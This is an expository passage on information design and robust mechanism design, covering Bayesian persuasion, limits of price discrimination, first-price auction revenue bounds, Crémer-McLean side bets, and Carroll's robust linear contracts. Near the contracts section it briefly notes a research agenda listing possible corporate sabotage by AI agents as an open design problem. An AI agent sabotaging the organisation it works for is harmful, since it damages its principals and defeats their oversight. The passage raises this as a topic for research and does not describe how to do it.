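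The sender gains by supplying information exactly when $V(\mu_0) > \hat v(\mu_0)$. The sender does best to disclose nothing if $\hat v$ is concave and everything if it is convex. For example, a prosecutor gains nothing from an investigation if the judge would convict without one.

The result depends on commitment. If the prosecutor privately learned the truth and could say whatever he liked, he would call every defendant guilty, and the judge would ignore him and acquit. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that their commitment assumption is weaker than it seems. Even if the prosecutor could withhold findings, the possible equilibrium outcomes would be the same as long as the judge knew which investigation he had chosen and could verify whatever he reported. Commitment is also common in practice, for example when researchers must register a drug trial before collecting data. If the sender cannot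 commit, the formula still gives an upper bound on how much he could gain from any form of communication.

A greater weakness, as *Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion* (2021) points out, is that the prosecutor must know exactly what will convince the judge. If the judge requires a probability of guilt of 0.55 instead of 0.5, the investigation above produces no convictions, while full disclosure would still produce a conviction rate of 30 per cent. A cautious prosecutor could aim for a belief of 0.6, which would produce a conviction rate of $0.3/0.6$, or 50 per cent, with any judge whose threshold is 0.6 or lower.

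### All the outcomes that information could produce

The prosecutor controlled everything the judge learned, but participants in a market or an auction have many sources of information. An outsider who knows the rules and the prior rarely knows what those sources are. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris found a way to describe every possible outcome without listing the sources.

Suppose there is an unknown state $\omega$, each participant $i$ starts with some information $t_i$, and each then chooses an action $a_i$. Imagine a mediator who knows $\omega$ and everyone's $t_i$, and privately recommends an action to each participant. Let $\psi(\omega,t,a)$ be the joint probability of the state, the initial information and the recommended actions. It is a Bayes correlated equilibrium if it agrees with the prior about $\omega$ and $t$, and if nobody can gain by disobeying a recommendation:

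$$\sum_{\omega,\,t_{-i},\,a_{-i}} \psi(\omega,t,a)\,\big[u_i(a_i,a_{-i},\omega)-u_i(a_i',a_{-i},\omega)\big] \ge 0$$

for every participant $i$, every $t_i$, every recommended action $a_i$ and every alternative $a_i'$.

Bergemann and Morris proved that the Bayes correlated equilibria are exactly the outcomes that can arise in a Bayesian equilibrium when players have some additional information. The mediator is only a device for the proof, which resembles that of the revelation principle.

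1. Take any additional information and any equilibrium that goes with it. Now let each participant learn only the action it would have taken. That action was a best choice after each piece of information that led to it, so it is also a best choice on average over them. The participant therefore obeys, and the outcome is a Bayes correlated equilibrium.
2. Conversely, take any Bayes correlated equilibrium and give each participant its recommendation as its additional information. Obeying is then an equilibrium, and it produces the outcome.

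Let $x$ be the probability that the judge convicts a guilty defendant and $y$ the probability that she convicts an innocent one. She obeys a recommendation to convict if $0.3x \ge 0.7y$. She obeys a recommendation to acquit if $0.7(1-y) \ge 0.3(1-x)$, which the first condition already implies. So an outcome is possible under some investigation exactly when $y \le 3x/7$. The conviction rate, $0.3x+0.7y$, can be anything from 0 to 0.6.

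If the judge had evidence of her own, she would have to be willing to obey no matter what that evidence showed. The more participants know at the start, the fewer outcomes additional information can produce. Economists can also use the result to work backward from outcomes, as *Inference on Auctions with Weak Assumptions on Information* (2017) does with auction data from bidders whose information the analyst does not know.

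When there are several participants, however, obedience may be only one of several equilibria. The theorem therefore shows which outcomes could arise, but it does not guarantee that a particular piece of information will produce the outcome its supplier wants.

### How far data about customers can move prices

A monopolist's customers value its product at 1, 2 or 3, with a third of them at each value. Production costs nothing. If the seller knows only these proportions, it charges 2, because a price of 1 earns 1 per customer, a price of 2 earns $2\times\frac23=\frac43$, and a price of 3 earns 1. Customers who value the product at 3 gain 1 each, or 1/3 on average over all customers, and those who value it at 1 don't buy.

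Suppose the seller learns something about each customer and can charge different prices to different groups. Three limits hold whatever it learns. The seller can always ignore the data, so its profit cannot fall below 4/3. Customers can refuse to buy, so their surplus cannot be negative. Profit and surplus together cannot exceed 2, the average value of the product. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2015), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, proved that these are the only limits, because every combination of profit and consumer surplus that satisfies them results from some way of dividing up the customers.

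Consumers can get anything from 0 to 2/3 while the seller's profit stays at 4/3. To see how, suppose 18 customers, six with each value, are divided into three groups.

| Group | Customers with value 1 | With value 2 | With value 3 | Most profitable prices | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 4 | 1, 2 or 3 | 12 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 6 |

In group A, the seller can sell to all 12 customers at a price of 1, to six at 2 or to four at 3, and earns 12 in each case. Its total profit is 24, or 4/3 per customer, whichever of these prices it chooses, but the choice matters a great deal to consumers.

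- At the lowest listed prices, everyone buys. Consumers gain 10 in group A and 2 in group B, which is 2/3 per customer.
- At a price of 2 everywhere, consumers gain 6, or 1/3 per customer, as they did without any data.
- At the highest listed prices, every buyer pays exactly what the product is worth to them, and consumers gain nothing.

If the seller learns every customer's value, it earns the full 2 per customer, and consumers again gain nothing. Splitting the customers at random among these cases produces every combination of profit and consumer gain in between, and on a graph these combinations fill a triangle.

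Earlier economists had mostly asked what happens when a seller splits its market in a given way. Arthur Pigou showed in 1920 that charging different prices in two markets with linear demand lowers total welfare, provided the seller would have served both at a single price. The triangle shows that no such conclusion holds for customer data in general. The same monopolist can leave the same customers better or worse off than a single price would, depending on how the data group them.

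The outcome that is best for consumers depends on the seller choosing the lower price when it is indifferent, but a small change to the groups removes this dependence. If we merge groups B and C and move one customer with value 3 from A into the merged group, the seller strictly prefers a price of 1 in A and 2 in the merged group. Consumers then gain 11 in total instead of 12.

Getting the data is a more serious difficulty. At the lowest prices, a customer with value 3 pays 1 in group A and 2 in group B. If the grouping relied on what customers said about themselves, those in group B would try to get into group A. Bergemann and colleagues note that customers would have a reason to misreport even to an intermediary that wanted to help them, so the intermediary must already know their values. A business that sells its data to shops has the opposite interest, since the most detailed data bring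 the shops the most profit.

The result also changes when the seller has more than one product. In *The Limits of Multi-Product Price Discrimination*, Haghpanah and Siegel (2021) asked when information can lead to an efficient outcome in which consumers keep all the gains. For a given set of consumer types, this is possible in every market if and only if the seller would maximize profit in each market by offering only its best product. If the seller would also offer cheaper versions in some markets, the outcome is impossible in at least one of them.

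Kuwahara (2026), in *A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'*, found an error in the 2015 paper's secondary claim that one group per price is always enough. Suppose half the customers have value 1 and half have value 2, and the seller tosses a coin between those prices. Sorting customers by the price they face gives two groups with the same composition, which the paper's definitions treat as one group with one price. The triangle result is still correct, and Kuwahara shows that one group per price reaches the whole triangle unless the seller, before learning anything, is indifferent between all the possible prices. For example, if values of 1, 2 and 3 are equally likely, the seller strictly prefers a price of 2, so one group per price is enough.

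### How little a first-price auction can earn

Bidders' information can matter as much to a seller as the auction format does. In *First-Price Auctions with General Information Structures*, Bergemann, Brooks and Morris study a two-bidder auction in which the winner pays its own bid. The item is worth the same to both bidders, and its value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. There is no reserve price, so the item always sells and the total surplus averages 1/2. The bidders' information affects only how they and the seller divide that surplus.

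| What the bidders know | Average revenue | Bidders' combined gain |
|---|---|---|
| Neither knows more than the prior | 1/2 | 0 |
| Both know the value | 1/2 | 0 |
| One knows the value, the other only the prior | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Each has a private signal, and the value equals the higher signal | 1/6 | 1/3 |

When both bidders have the same information, they compete until the price reaches what they expect the item to be worth. When only one knows the value $v$, that bidder bids $v/2$, and the other bids at random between 0 and 1/2. The uninformed bidder wins with a bid of $b$ only when $v$ is below $2b$. In those cases the item is worth $b$ on average, so the uninformed bidder makes no profit on average, whatever it bids.

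In the last row, each bidder draws its signal independently, with probability $\sqrt{s}$ that the signal is below $s$. In equilibrium, a bidder with signal $s$ bids $s/3$. The winning bid is therefore a third of the item's value, so the seller receives 1/6 on average.

No information could push average revenue lower than that. The reason is simplest to follow when each bidder is equally likely to win and the winning bid $\beta(v)$ rises with the value. Suppose one bidder replaces all its bids below $\beta(w)$ with $\beta(w)$. It now wins whenever the value is below $w$, instead of half the time, but it pays more. If this is not to be profitable, then

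$$\int_0^w \big(v-\beta(w)\big)\,dv \;\le\; \frac12\int_0^w \big(v-\beta(v)\big)\,dv,$$

which rearranges to

$$\beta(w) \;\ge\; \frac w4 + \frac1{2w}\int_0^w \beta(v)\,dv.$$

Bids cannot be negative, so $\beta(w)$ is at least $w/4$. Putting that bound into the integral raises it to $w/4 + w/16$. Repeating the step adds $w/64$, then smaller terms, and the sum approaches $w/3$. If the winning bid were lower than $w/3$, some bidder would want to bid higher. Bergemann and colleagues show that dropping the simplifying assumptions doesn't lower the bound, and they derive similar bounds for other distributions of values.

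When the bidders' values differ, information can also determine who gets the item. Suppose two bidders have independent values, uniform between 0 and 1. If each knows its own value, the bidder with the higher value wins, and on average the seller earns 1/3 and the bidders together gain 1/3. Now suppose each bidder sees only the other's value, as might happen with two collectors who each know the other's collection better than their own. In one equilibrium, each bids half of the value it sees. A bidder that bids $t/2$ wins when its own value is below $t$. Its value is then $t/2$ on average, so its expected profit is zero whatever it bids. The seller still earns 1/3, but the item always goes to the bidder who values it less, and the bidders gain nothing. Bergemann and colleagues show that the total surplus can't be smaller than this, whatever information the bidders have.

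A seller who doesn't know what bidders know can use such bounds to compare auctions by their worst cases, or to choose the rules with the best worst case.

### Side bets when bidders' information is correlated

In Myerson's example with values of 10 and 100, the seller could take the bidders' whole information rent because each bidder's value was evidence about the other's. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in the 1980s that sellers can do this quite generally when bidders' values are correlated.

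Suppose two bidders each value an item at either 6 or 12. Both values are 6 with probability 1/3, both are 12 with probability 1/3, and each of the two mixed cases has probability 1/6. A bidder who knows only their own value, whether 6 or 12, therefore believes there is a 2/3 chance that the other bidder has the same value.

In a second-price auction, a bidder with value 6 never makes a profit. A bidder with value 12 gains 6 if its rival has value 6, and nothing otherwise, so its expected gain is $6\times\frac13=2$. The seller earns 8 on average, out of a possible 10.

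The seller can collect the other 2 by requiring every bidder to accept a side bet on its rival's report. Let the bidder pay $a$ if the rival reports 6 and $b$ if the rival reports 12. The bet should cost a bidder with value 6 nothing on average, and should cost a bidder with value 12 exactly its expected gain:

$$\tfrac23a+\tfrac13b=0,\qquad \tfrac13a+\tfrac23b=2.$$

The solution is $a=-2$ and $b=4$, so each bidder receives 2 if its rival reports 6 and pays 4 if its rival reports 12. Here is what a bidder ends up with from the auction and the bet together.

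| Bidder's value | Rival's value is 6 | Rival's value is 12 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 + 2 = 2 | 0 − 4 = −4 | 0 |
| 12 | 6 + 2 = 8 | 0 − 4 = −4 | 0 |

A bidder's report doesn't affect its own bet, so truthful bidding is still a dominant strategy. Both types expect to break even, so they are just willing to take part. The seller's average revenue is 10, the same as if it could see everyone's value.

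The trick works because the two types hold different beliefs. A bidder with value 12 thinks its rival is likely to report a high value, so it expects to lose more than a bidder with value 6 would on a bet that loses money when the rival does so. With more than two types, the seller can solve the corresponding equations whenever no type's beliefs are a linear combination of the other types' beliefs. Randomly chosen joint probabilities almost always satisfy this condition. Taken literally, the model implies that information rents should hardly ever exist, and most economists have concluded that it leaves something out.

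One suspicious feature is the size of the bets. Let $q$ be the probability that the two values match, so that the rent of a bidder with value 12 is $6(1-q)$. The equations then give

$$a=-\frac{6(1-q)^2}{2q-1},\qquad b=\frac{6q(1-q)}{2q-1}.$$

If $q$ is 0.51, the values are nearly independent, and each bidder must accept a bet that pays it about 72 or costs it about 75, even though the item is worth at most 12. If $q$ is exactly 0.5, no bet can take away the expected gain of 3 that a bidder with value 12 keeps. A very slight correlation is therefore enough for the seller to eliminate that gain.

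Risk aversion and limited liability both limit such bets. A risk-averse bidder refuses a large gamble that only breaks even on average, so the seller must pay it to take part, and pay more as the stakes rise. Limited liability means that the seller cannot collect more than a bidder has or, in a stricter version, cannot leave the bidder worse off than if it had stayed away. The scheme fails entirely under the stricter version. A bidder with value 6 earns nothing in the auction, so the seller can never charge it for the bet, and the bet can then break even for that bidder only if both payments are zero.

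Zvika Neeman raised a different objection in 2004, that two people can have the same beliefs about a rival but value the item differently. In Crémer and McLean's model, only a bidder with value 12 thinks that its rival probably has value 12, so the seller can infer a bidder's value from its beliefs. Suppose instead that some bidders with value 12 have the same beliefs as those with value 6. Any bet then costs both groups the same on average. If the seller makes the bet cheap enough for a bidder with value 6 to accept, a bidder with value 12 and the same beliefs keeps its whole gain from the auction as a rent. The seller can still charge bidders for differences in belief, but not for differences in value alone.

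The seller also has to know those beliefs precisely. Suppose it designs the bets for a match probability of $q=2/3$, but the bidders think it is 0.6. A bidder with value 6 now expects to lose $0.4\times4-0.6\times2=0.4$ on the bet, so that bidder stays away, and the seller loses sales that an ordinary second-price auction would have made.

### Knowledge that removes a bad equilibrium

In Crémer and McLean's scheme, correlated information helped the seller take the bidders' surplus. A designer can also use correlation to check one informant against another, as in proposals for scoring AI agents on one another's reports. But the informants may then settle on the wrong equilibrium. Yan (2025), in *Information About Other Agents in Mechanism Design*, shows that giving someone else a little information about the informants can solve this problem.

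In Yan's example, a company's board relies on a senior and a junior analyst, who each privately observe whether demand looks high or low. Their observations match with probability 2/3, and high and low are equally likely. The board wants to invest if both analysts saw high demand, change nothing if only the senior analyst did, and exit the market if the senior analyst saw low demand. The analysts care only about money, and the board pays each of them 1 if their reports agree and nothing otherwise.

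Honesty is an equilibrium because an analyst who expects the other to be honest has a 2/3 chance of matching by telling the truth and a 1/3 chance by lying. But there are also three bad equilibria. In two of them, both analysts always report high demand or both always report low demand, and they are paid every time. In the third, both report the opposite of what they saw, which pays as well as honesty.

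Matthew Jackson's 1991 work on such problems suggests a remedy. The board lets anyone propose a different rule for turning the analysts' reports into decisions. It adopts the proposal only if the proposer would gain nothing from it when the analysts are honest. So if someone makes a proposal that passes this test, that is evidence that the analysts are lying.

A compliance officer can expose the analysts who always report high demand. The officer gets a payoff of 2 if the company changes nothing, −1 if it invests and 0 if it leaves the market. Suppose the officer proposes that the company change nothing when both reports are high and invest otherwise. With honest analysts, the officer's expected payoff is 0 under both the old rule and the new one, so the proposal passes the test. If the analysts always report high demand, the proposal raises the officer's payoff from −1 to 2. A similar proposal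 exposes analysts who always report low demand.

Nobody can expose analysts who always report the opposite of what they observe. Two high observations are as likely as two low ones, and the two kinds of disagreement are also equally likely, so the reversed reports follow the same pattern as honest ones. For anyone who knows only the prior, a proposal is worth the same in both cases.

Now suppose the chief executive gets a hint about what the junior analyst saw, and the hint is right 75 per cent of the time. She gets 9 if the company invests, 6 if it leaves things as they are and 3 if it leaves the market, minus what it pays the analysts. If the hint is "high", she thinks that both analysts saw high demand with probability 1/2 and that both saw low demand with probability 1/6. She can propose swapping the decision that follows two high reports with the one that follows two low reports. If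 the analysts are honest, the swap would lower her average payoff by $6\times(\frac12-\frac16)=2$, so the board will accept it. If they report the opposite of what they saw, the swap raises her average payoff by 2. After the hint "low", she can propose swapping the decisions that follow the two kinds of disagreement, which would lose her 0.5 if the analysts are honest and gain her 0.5 if they report the opposite. This eliminates the third bad equilibrium, as would any hint that is right more than half the time.

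The effect of a hint depends on who gets it. If the senior analyst saw low demand and got the same hint that the junior analyst saw high demand, he would put the probability of that at 0.6 and report high demand to match. Yan proves more generally that extra information about others never helps a designer who only needs honesty to be one of the equilibria. It can only add conditions that honesty must meet, because if honesty is best after every possible hint, it is also best on average, and so without any hint. Yan therefore gives extra information only to participants for whom truthful reporting is a dominant strategy, such as the chief executive, who has no private information to misreport.

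Yan's general result is a sufficient condition. For each bad equilibrium that nobody can already expose, there must be a different participant who has a dominant strategy and would prefer honest reports in at least two situations that the lie disguises. Other participants must be able to expose the remaining bad equilibria without extra information. The rules that achieve this are elaborate. Participants may submit alternative decision rules along with their reports, and if several do so at once, a contest in which they name lists of integers determines whose rule applies. The participants must also agree on the prior and know how accurate the hints are.

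## Can rules work when the designer does not know what participants believe?

Many rules that are optimal on paper depend on numbers that a real designer could only guess. The seller who used side bets needed the exact probability that two bidders' values match, and Yan's board needed everyone to agree on a prior. The economist Robert Wilson objected to such assumptions in 1987, in *Game-theoretic analyses of trading processes*. He thought game theory was good at analysing trading rules, which traders do all know, but weak when it also assumed that everyone knows how likely one trader thinks it is that another has a high value. He expected progress to come from "repeated weakening of common knowledge assumptions", a view economists now call the Wilson doctrine.

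Bergemann and Morris (2012) write in *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design* that practitioners often find optimal mechanisms too complicated and argue for simpler ones that look worse in theory. Theorists had responded, somewhat ad hoc, by insisting on simple mechanisms or on strong standards of prediction. Bergemann and Morris reasoned that if the optimal rule is too delicate to use, the model has probably misdescribed the designer's problem. They therefore included the designer's lack of knowledge in the model to see whether simple rules would then be optimal.

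Small changes in what bidders know can overturn standard results. Myerson's revenue-equivalence theorem assumes that each bidder's beliefs about its rivals match the common prior. When Hanming Fang and Stephen Morris let each bidder also see a noisy signal of its rival's value, first-price and second-price auctions no longer earned the same on average, and neither format always earned more.

### Rules that work for every belief

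Economists handle beliefs by including them in a participant's type. A bidder's type covers what it knows about the item, what it thinks its rivals know, what it thinks they think, and so on. The outcome the designer wants usually depends only on participants' values. For example, the designer may want the item to go to whoever values it most. In *Robust mechanism design* (2005), Bergemann and Morris asked when a designer can get such an outcome in equilibrium whatever the participants believe.

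An ex post equilibrium is always enough for a rule to work whatever participants believe, since it doesn't depend on the probabilities they attach to one another's types. Bergemann and Morris asked whether a designer could rely on a weaker condition by fitting the payments to people's beliefs, as Crémer and McLean's seller did. Often this is impossible, because a rule that works for every belief must also work for a participant who is certain of the others' types.

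Suppose a seller wants the item to go to the bidder with the higher value, and one bidder is certain that its rival's value is 7. That bidder must win if its own value is above 7 and lose if it is below 7. It must expect to pay the same amount for every winning report, or it would choose the cheapest one. The same holds for losing reports. If winning cost over 7 more than losing, a bidder with a value just above 7 would prefer to lose. If it cost less than 7 more, a bidder with a value just below 7 would prefer to win. So winning must cost exactly 7 more than losing. The same argument works for any rival value, so if losers pay nothing, the winner must pay the rival's value, as in a second-price auction.

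The general proof also uses participants who are certain of the others' information. It combines the payments that keep each of them honest into an ex post rule. This works if the designer has chosen one outcome, including any payments, for each combination of values, or can set payments without restriction.

Bergemann and Morris found settings where payments must add up to zero and each set of beliefs that participants might hold has a rule that works, but no rule works ex post. The payments that keep one participant honest come from one imagined set of beliefs, and those that keep another honest come from a different set, so together they may not add up to zero.

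Where the equivalence holds, designers have a reason to prefer simple rules. They can use an ex post rule without asking participants about their beliefs, and it can achieve anything that complicated payments based on those beliefs can.

However, the seller may earn less. In the side-bet example, a bidder with value 6 who was certain its rival would report 12 would expect to lose 4 and refuse to take part. If the seller wants every bidder to take part regardless of the bidder's beliefs, it has to drop these charges, and its average revenue falls from 10 back to 8.

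### Participants who know more than one thing

Ex post rules can use information that matters to several people, as in the oil auction, where each bidder knew one number. This is much harder when a participant has two pieces of information.

Suppose two bidders want a painting. Each knows how much pleasure they would get from owning it and has a private signal about its resale value, which is the sum of the two signals. The resale value is the same for both bidders, so the painting should go to the one who would enjoy it more. Bidder 2's pleasure is 4 and their signal is 2. The table shows four possible types of bidder 1.

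| Bidder 1's pleasure | Bidder 1's signal | Painting's total worth to bidder 1 | Should bidder 1 win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 10 | No |
| 5 | 3 | 10 | Yes |
| 3 | 6 | 11 | No |
| 5 | 4 | 11 | Yes |

The painting is worth 10 to both of the first two types, but the rule requires one to lose and the other to win. To keep either type from imitating the other, winning must cost exactly 10 more than losing. By the same reasoning, the difference must be 11 for the last two types. But once bidder 2 has reported, every winning report by bidder 1 must lead to the same price, so no payments can make this rule work ex post. Bikhchandani points out that a single number cannot summarise what such a bidder knows, because its rivals care only about its estimate of the common value.

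In *The Limits of Ex-Post Implementation*, Jehiel, Meyer-Ter-Vehn and colleagues (2006) proved a much broader result for settings that allow payments and in which participants each have several dimensions of information that affect one another's values. In generic settings of this kind, the only deterministic rules that work ex post choose the same alternative whatever anyone reports. "Generic" here excludes valuations that happen to satisfy some exact relationship.

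Suppose a rule chooses A for some reports and B for others. The others' reports fix how much more a participant pays under A than under B, so the participant must be indifferent at the boundary between the reports that lead to A and those that lead to B. If the participant has two signals, this boundary is a curve, and its slope is the rate at which one signal substitutes for the other. The rule has to fit all participants' trade-offs at once, which requires certain rates of substitution to coincide for everyone. Generic valuations don't satisfy this requirement. If each participant has only one signal, the boundary is a single point, so there is no slope to match.

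Some ordinary situations are not generic in this sense. If a seller offers a painting to one buyer at a fixed price and nobody else cares who owns it, the outcome depends on the buyer's information, and the buyer has no reason to lie.

Relaxing the standard to Bayesian incentive compatibility does not generally make efficiency possible. Jehiel and Moldovanu (1999), in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*, show that an efficient rule then requires a participant's own trade-off between signals to agree with society's. With several signals, this happens only in special cases, such as when values are private. A more promising relaxation, studied by Jehiel, Meyer-Ter-Vehn and colleagues (2007) in *Posterior Implementation versus Ex-Post Implementation*, requires a strategy to be optimal only given the information the mechanism releases. They give an example in which the impossibility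 disappears.

### Setting payments after seeing data

The seller of the painting could solve the problem by waiting until the resale value is known and then charging the winner that value plus the loser's pleasure. Whatever the resale value is, the winner gains the difference between its own pleasure and the loser's, so each bidder wants to win exactly when it would enjoy the painting more than the other would.

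Bergemann, Bojko and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Mechanism Design*, generalise this idea. Let $\omega$ be the unknown fact that matters to everyone, $\hat\omega$ an estimate that the designer obtains after the decision, and $\theta_j$ participant $j$'s reported preferences. The designer chooses the decision $x^*$ from the reports alone, and then pays participant $i$

$$h_i+\sum_{j\ne i}u_j(x^*,\hat\omega,\theta_j),$$

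where $h_i$ may depend on the others' reports and the data but not on $i$'s own report. This is VCG with the others' values calculated from data instead of from reports about $\omega$. What $i$ says about $\omega$ can affect its payment only by changing the decision.

In one example, two participants must agree on a number. Each wants it to equal the unknown $\omega$ plus a personal bias, and loses the square of any error. With suitable payments, a participant pays on average a quarter of the squared difference between the two biases, and receives the square of the amount by which its signal moves the best estimate of $\omega$. If the biases differ by 2 and the signal moves the estimate by 3, the participant pays 1 and receives 9.

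The mechanism proposed by Bergemann and colleagues needs only an estimate of $\omega$ that arrives after the decision and before the final payments. The data need not show anyone's realised payoff, whereas Claudio Mezzetti's 2004 mechanism required participants to observe their payoffs and report them in a second round. If payoffs are linear in $\omega$, an estimate that is right on average is enough for truthful reporting to be an ex post equilibrium. For many other payoffs, the most anyone can gain by lying shrinks towards zero as the data improve. The designer cannot build the estimate from the original reports, even if together they would reveal $\omega$ exactly, because participants could then manipulate their payments.

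In online advertising, how well a rule works depends heavily on having the right data. Suppose two advertisers compete for one slot and value a click at \$3 and \$2. If both ads would attract clicks at the same unknown rate, the platform can charge the winner \$2 per click. The first advertiser gains \$1 per click whatever the rate is, so it has no reason to lie about the rate.

Now suppose users would click on the first ad 2 per cent of the time and on the second 5 per cent of the time. Showing the first ad is worth 6 cents and showing the second is worth 10, so the second should win. But if the price is \$2 per click, the first advertiser can exaggerate its click rate, win the slot and gain \$1 per click. The platform should instead charge it 10 cents each time its ad appears, but calculating that charge requires the click rate of the ad that isn't shown. The platform may know that rate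 from other auctions. Otherwise it can show the losing ad occasionally, but the payments become extreme. If the second advertiser wins and the platform shows the first ad 1 per cent of the time, the second must pay \$300 for each click on the first ad for its charge to average the correct 6 cents.

The method also fails if one participant's payoff depends directly on another's preferences and not just on the shared fact. It meets Wilson's demand only in part, because although participants need no beliefs about one another's types, the designer must still know how their signals relate to $\omega$ to choose the best decision.

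### A contract for an agent with unknown options

A designer may also not know what a participant can do. In *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, Carroll (2015) studies a designer who hires an agent, cannot observe the agent's action, and pays according to output. The designer knows some of the actions available to the agent but has no idea what the others might be, and cannot assign probabilities to them. The designer therefore judges each contract by the lowest average profit it could produce.

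Suppose one known action produces 100 on average and costs the agent 25. If the designer knew that the agent had no other way to earn anything, the designer could pay 25 and keep 75. Now suppose the agent may have other actions, and the designer offers a share $\alpha$ of output. The following steps give the designer's guaranteed profit.

1. The agent can get $100\alpha-25$ from the known action, so it will choose another action only if that gives it at least as much.
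2. Actions cannot have negative costs, so the agent's average pay must be at least $100\alpha-25$ whatever it does.
3. For every unit it pays the agent, the designer keeps $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$. Its average profit is therefore at least

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}(100\alpha-25)=(1-\alpha)\left(100-\frac{25}{\alpha}\right).$$

| Agent's share | Designer's profit from the known action | Guaranteed profit |
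|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 60 | 22.5 |
| 0.50 | 50 | 25 |
| 0.60 | 40 | 23.3 |
| 0.75 | 25 | 16.7 |

The guarantee is highest, at 25, when the agent's share is 1/2. The known action then gives the agent 25 after costs, so the agent prefers a free action only if it produces more than 50. In the worst case, it produces barely more than that, and the designer gets about 25. With a share of 1/4, the known action leaves the agent with nothing after costs, so the agent could prefer a free action that produces almost no output.

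A bonus can be much less robust. Suppose the known action always produces exactly 100, and the designer pays 50 whenever output reaches 80. The agent again gets 25 after costs. But if the agent also had a free action that produced 80 slightly more than half the time and nothing otherwise, the agent would prefer it, and the designer would be left with about 15 on average.

Carroll proves that no contract with a fixed pay schedule has a better guarantee than the best linear one. The designer knows only that an unknown action must give the agent at least as much as the known ones. For any contract with a positive guarantee, except the one that pays nothing, a straight-line relation between profit and pay produces this guarantee. If the designer replaces the contract with that line, the agent earns at least as much at every level of output and the guarantee doesn't fall. Removing any fixed payment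 from the new contract then saves money without changing the agent's choice.

Offering the agent a menu of contracts does not improve the guarantee either. Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, shows that randomising among linear contracts can improve it whenever the best linear contract gives the agent a positive share. This assumes that the designer regards randomising as protection against the worst case.

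The model also assumes that output cannot fall below zero and that the agent never has to pay the designer. Step 3 depends on these two assumptions, which together rule out severe harm. If an action could do damage the agent did not pay for, profit would no longer be a fixed multiple of pay. Suppose the agent gets half of any positive output and nothing when output is negative. If a free action produced 100 slightly more than half the time and otherwise did 1,000 of damage, the agent would choose it because it would pay just over 25 on average. The designer would lose about 475 on average.

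If the designer knows that damage cannot exceed $D$, it can restore the fixed relation by paying the agent a share of $y+D$, where $y$ is output. Carroll's formula then gives a best guarantee of

$$125-10\sqrt{100+D}.$$

The designer's guaranteed profit falls to zero at $D=56.25$, where the agent's share is 40 per cent and the designer pays 22.5 even for zero output. If greater damage is possible, the designer cannot guarantee a profit from hiring the agent. The problem would disappear if the agent could cover any loss, because the designer could then sell it the whole project for 75. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, gives corporate sabotage as an example of the harm Carroll excludes. It lists finding the best mechanism for AI agents that might be capable of such harm as an open problem.

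Actions that the agent enjoys or profits from privately also weaken the guarantee. If an unknown action could be worth up to $b$ to the agent apart from pay, the best guarantee is $(10-\sqrt{25+b})^2$. It falls from 25 when $b$ is 0 to 16 when $b$ is 11, and reaches zero when $b$ is 75. Carroll therefore warns against using the model where an agent could steal all the output.

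## How much can misreporting gain a participant, and how much can it cost everyone else?

A mechanism is not strategy-proof if even one participant could gain a penny by lying in one unlikely situation. The label therefore doesn't separate that mechanism from one where participants can often gain a lot by lying. First-price auctions, most voting rules and many school-assignment systems are not strategy-proof, so a designer choosing among them needs to know how much a participant can gain by lying and how much the lying harms everyone else. The designer has to measure both, because even a tiny gain can come with severe harm to the outcome, while some large gains do no harm.

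### Measuring the gain

The misreporting gain is the most a participant can add to its expected payoff by departing from the truth. For participant $i$ with type $\theta_i$, in a direct mechanism with outcome function $f$, it is

$$\max_{\theta_i'}\; E\big[u_i(f(\theta_i',\theta_{-i}),\theta_i)\big]-E\big[u_i(f(\theta_i,\theta_{-i}),\theta_i)\big].$$

Machine-learning papers call this quantity regret.

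Suppose a bidder in a first-price auction values the item at 0.8 and faces one rival, who bids its true value, which is uniform on $[0,1]$. A truthful bid of 0.8 gains nothing. A bid of $b$ wins with probability $b$, so its average gain is $(0.8-b)\,b$. This is highest at $b=0.4$, where the bidder gains 0.16 by misreporting.

The figure depends on how the rival behaves and on what the bidder knows.

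| Rival's bid | What the bidder knows about it | Gain over a truthful bid |
|---|---|---|
| The rival's true value | Only the distribution | 0.16 |
| Half the rival's value | Only the distribution | 0.32 |
| The rival's true value | The exact bid | 0.32 on average |
| 0 | The exact bid | Almost 0.8 |

Lecture notes from the University of Pennsylvania's *Differential Privacy in Game Theory and Mechanism Design* (2014) scale payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 and call a mechanism approximately truthful, with error $\varepsilon$, if no participant can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by lying, whatever the others report. A first-price auction does as badly as possible on this demanding measure, because a bidder with value 1 could gain almost 1 by underbidding if all rivals bid 0. Averaging the gain over likely reports is more realistic, but only if the assumed distribution is right.

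### Measuring the harm

If both bidders in the example bid half their values, each stands to gain a lot by misreporting, yet the item still goes to the bidder who values it more. Misreporting becomes harmful when the bidders shade their bids by different amounts, because the item can then go to the one who values it less.

Suppose one bidder's value is uniform on $[0,1]$ and the other's is uniform on $[0,2]$. In equilibrium the weaker bidder shades its bid less, because it faces stronger competition. With a value of 0.9 it bids about 0.55, while the stronger bidder, with a value of 1.3, bids about 0.52 and loses. Averaged over all possible values, such misallocations reduce the item's value to the winner by about 2 per cent, compared with always giving it to the bidder who values it most.

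*The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (2016) defines an auction format's price of anarchy as the smallest ratio of expected welfare in equilibrium to the greatest possible expected welfare, over all numbers of bidders and all distributions of their values. A ratio of 1 means that no equilibrium loses any expected welfare.

A simple argument shows that first-price auctions achieve at least half of the maximum possible welfare in equilibrium. The argument does not require writing down the equilibrium, which nobody can do for every first-price auction.

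1. Let $p$ be the highest bid in equilibrium. A bidder with value $v$ could switch to bidding $v/2$. If $p$ is below $v/2$, this wins the item at a profit of $v/2$, and otherwise the bidder loses nothing. The switch therefore yields at least $v/2-p$, and never less than zero.
2. In equilibrium, no bidder gains by switching. The bidders' combined profit is therefore, on average, at least half the highest value minus $p$.
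3. The seller receives $p$. Profit and revenue together make up total welfare, so welfare averages at least half the highest value.

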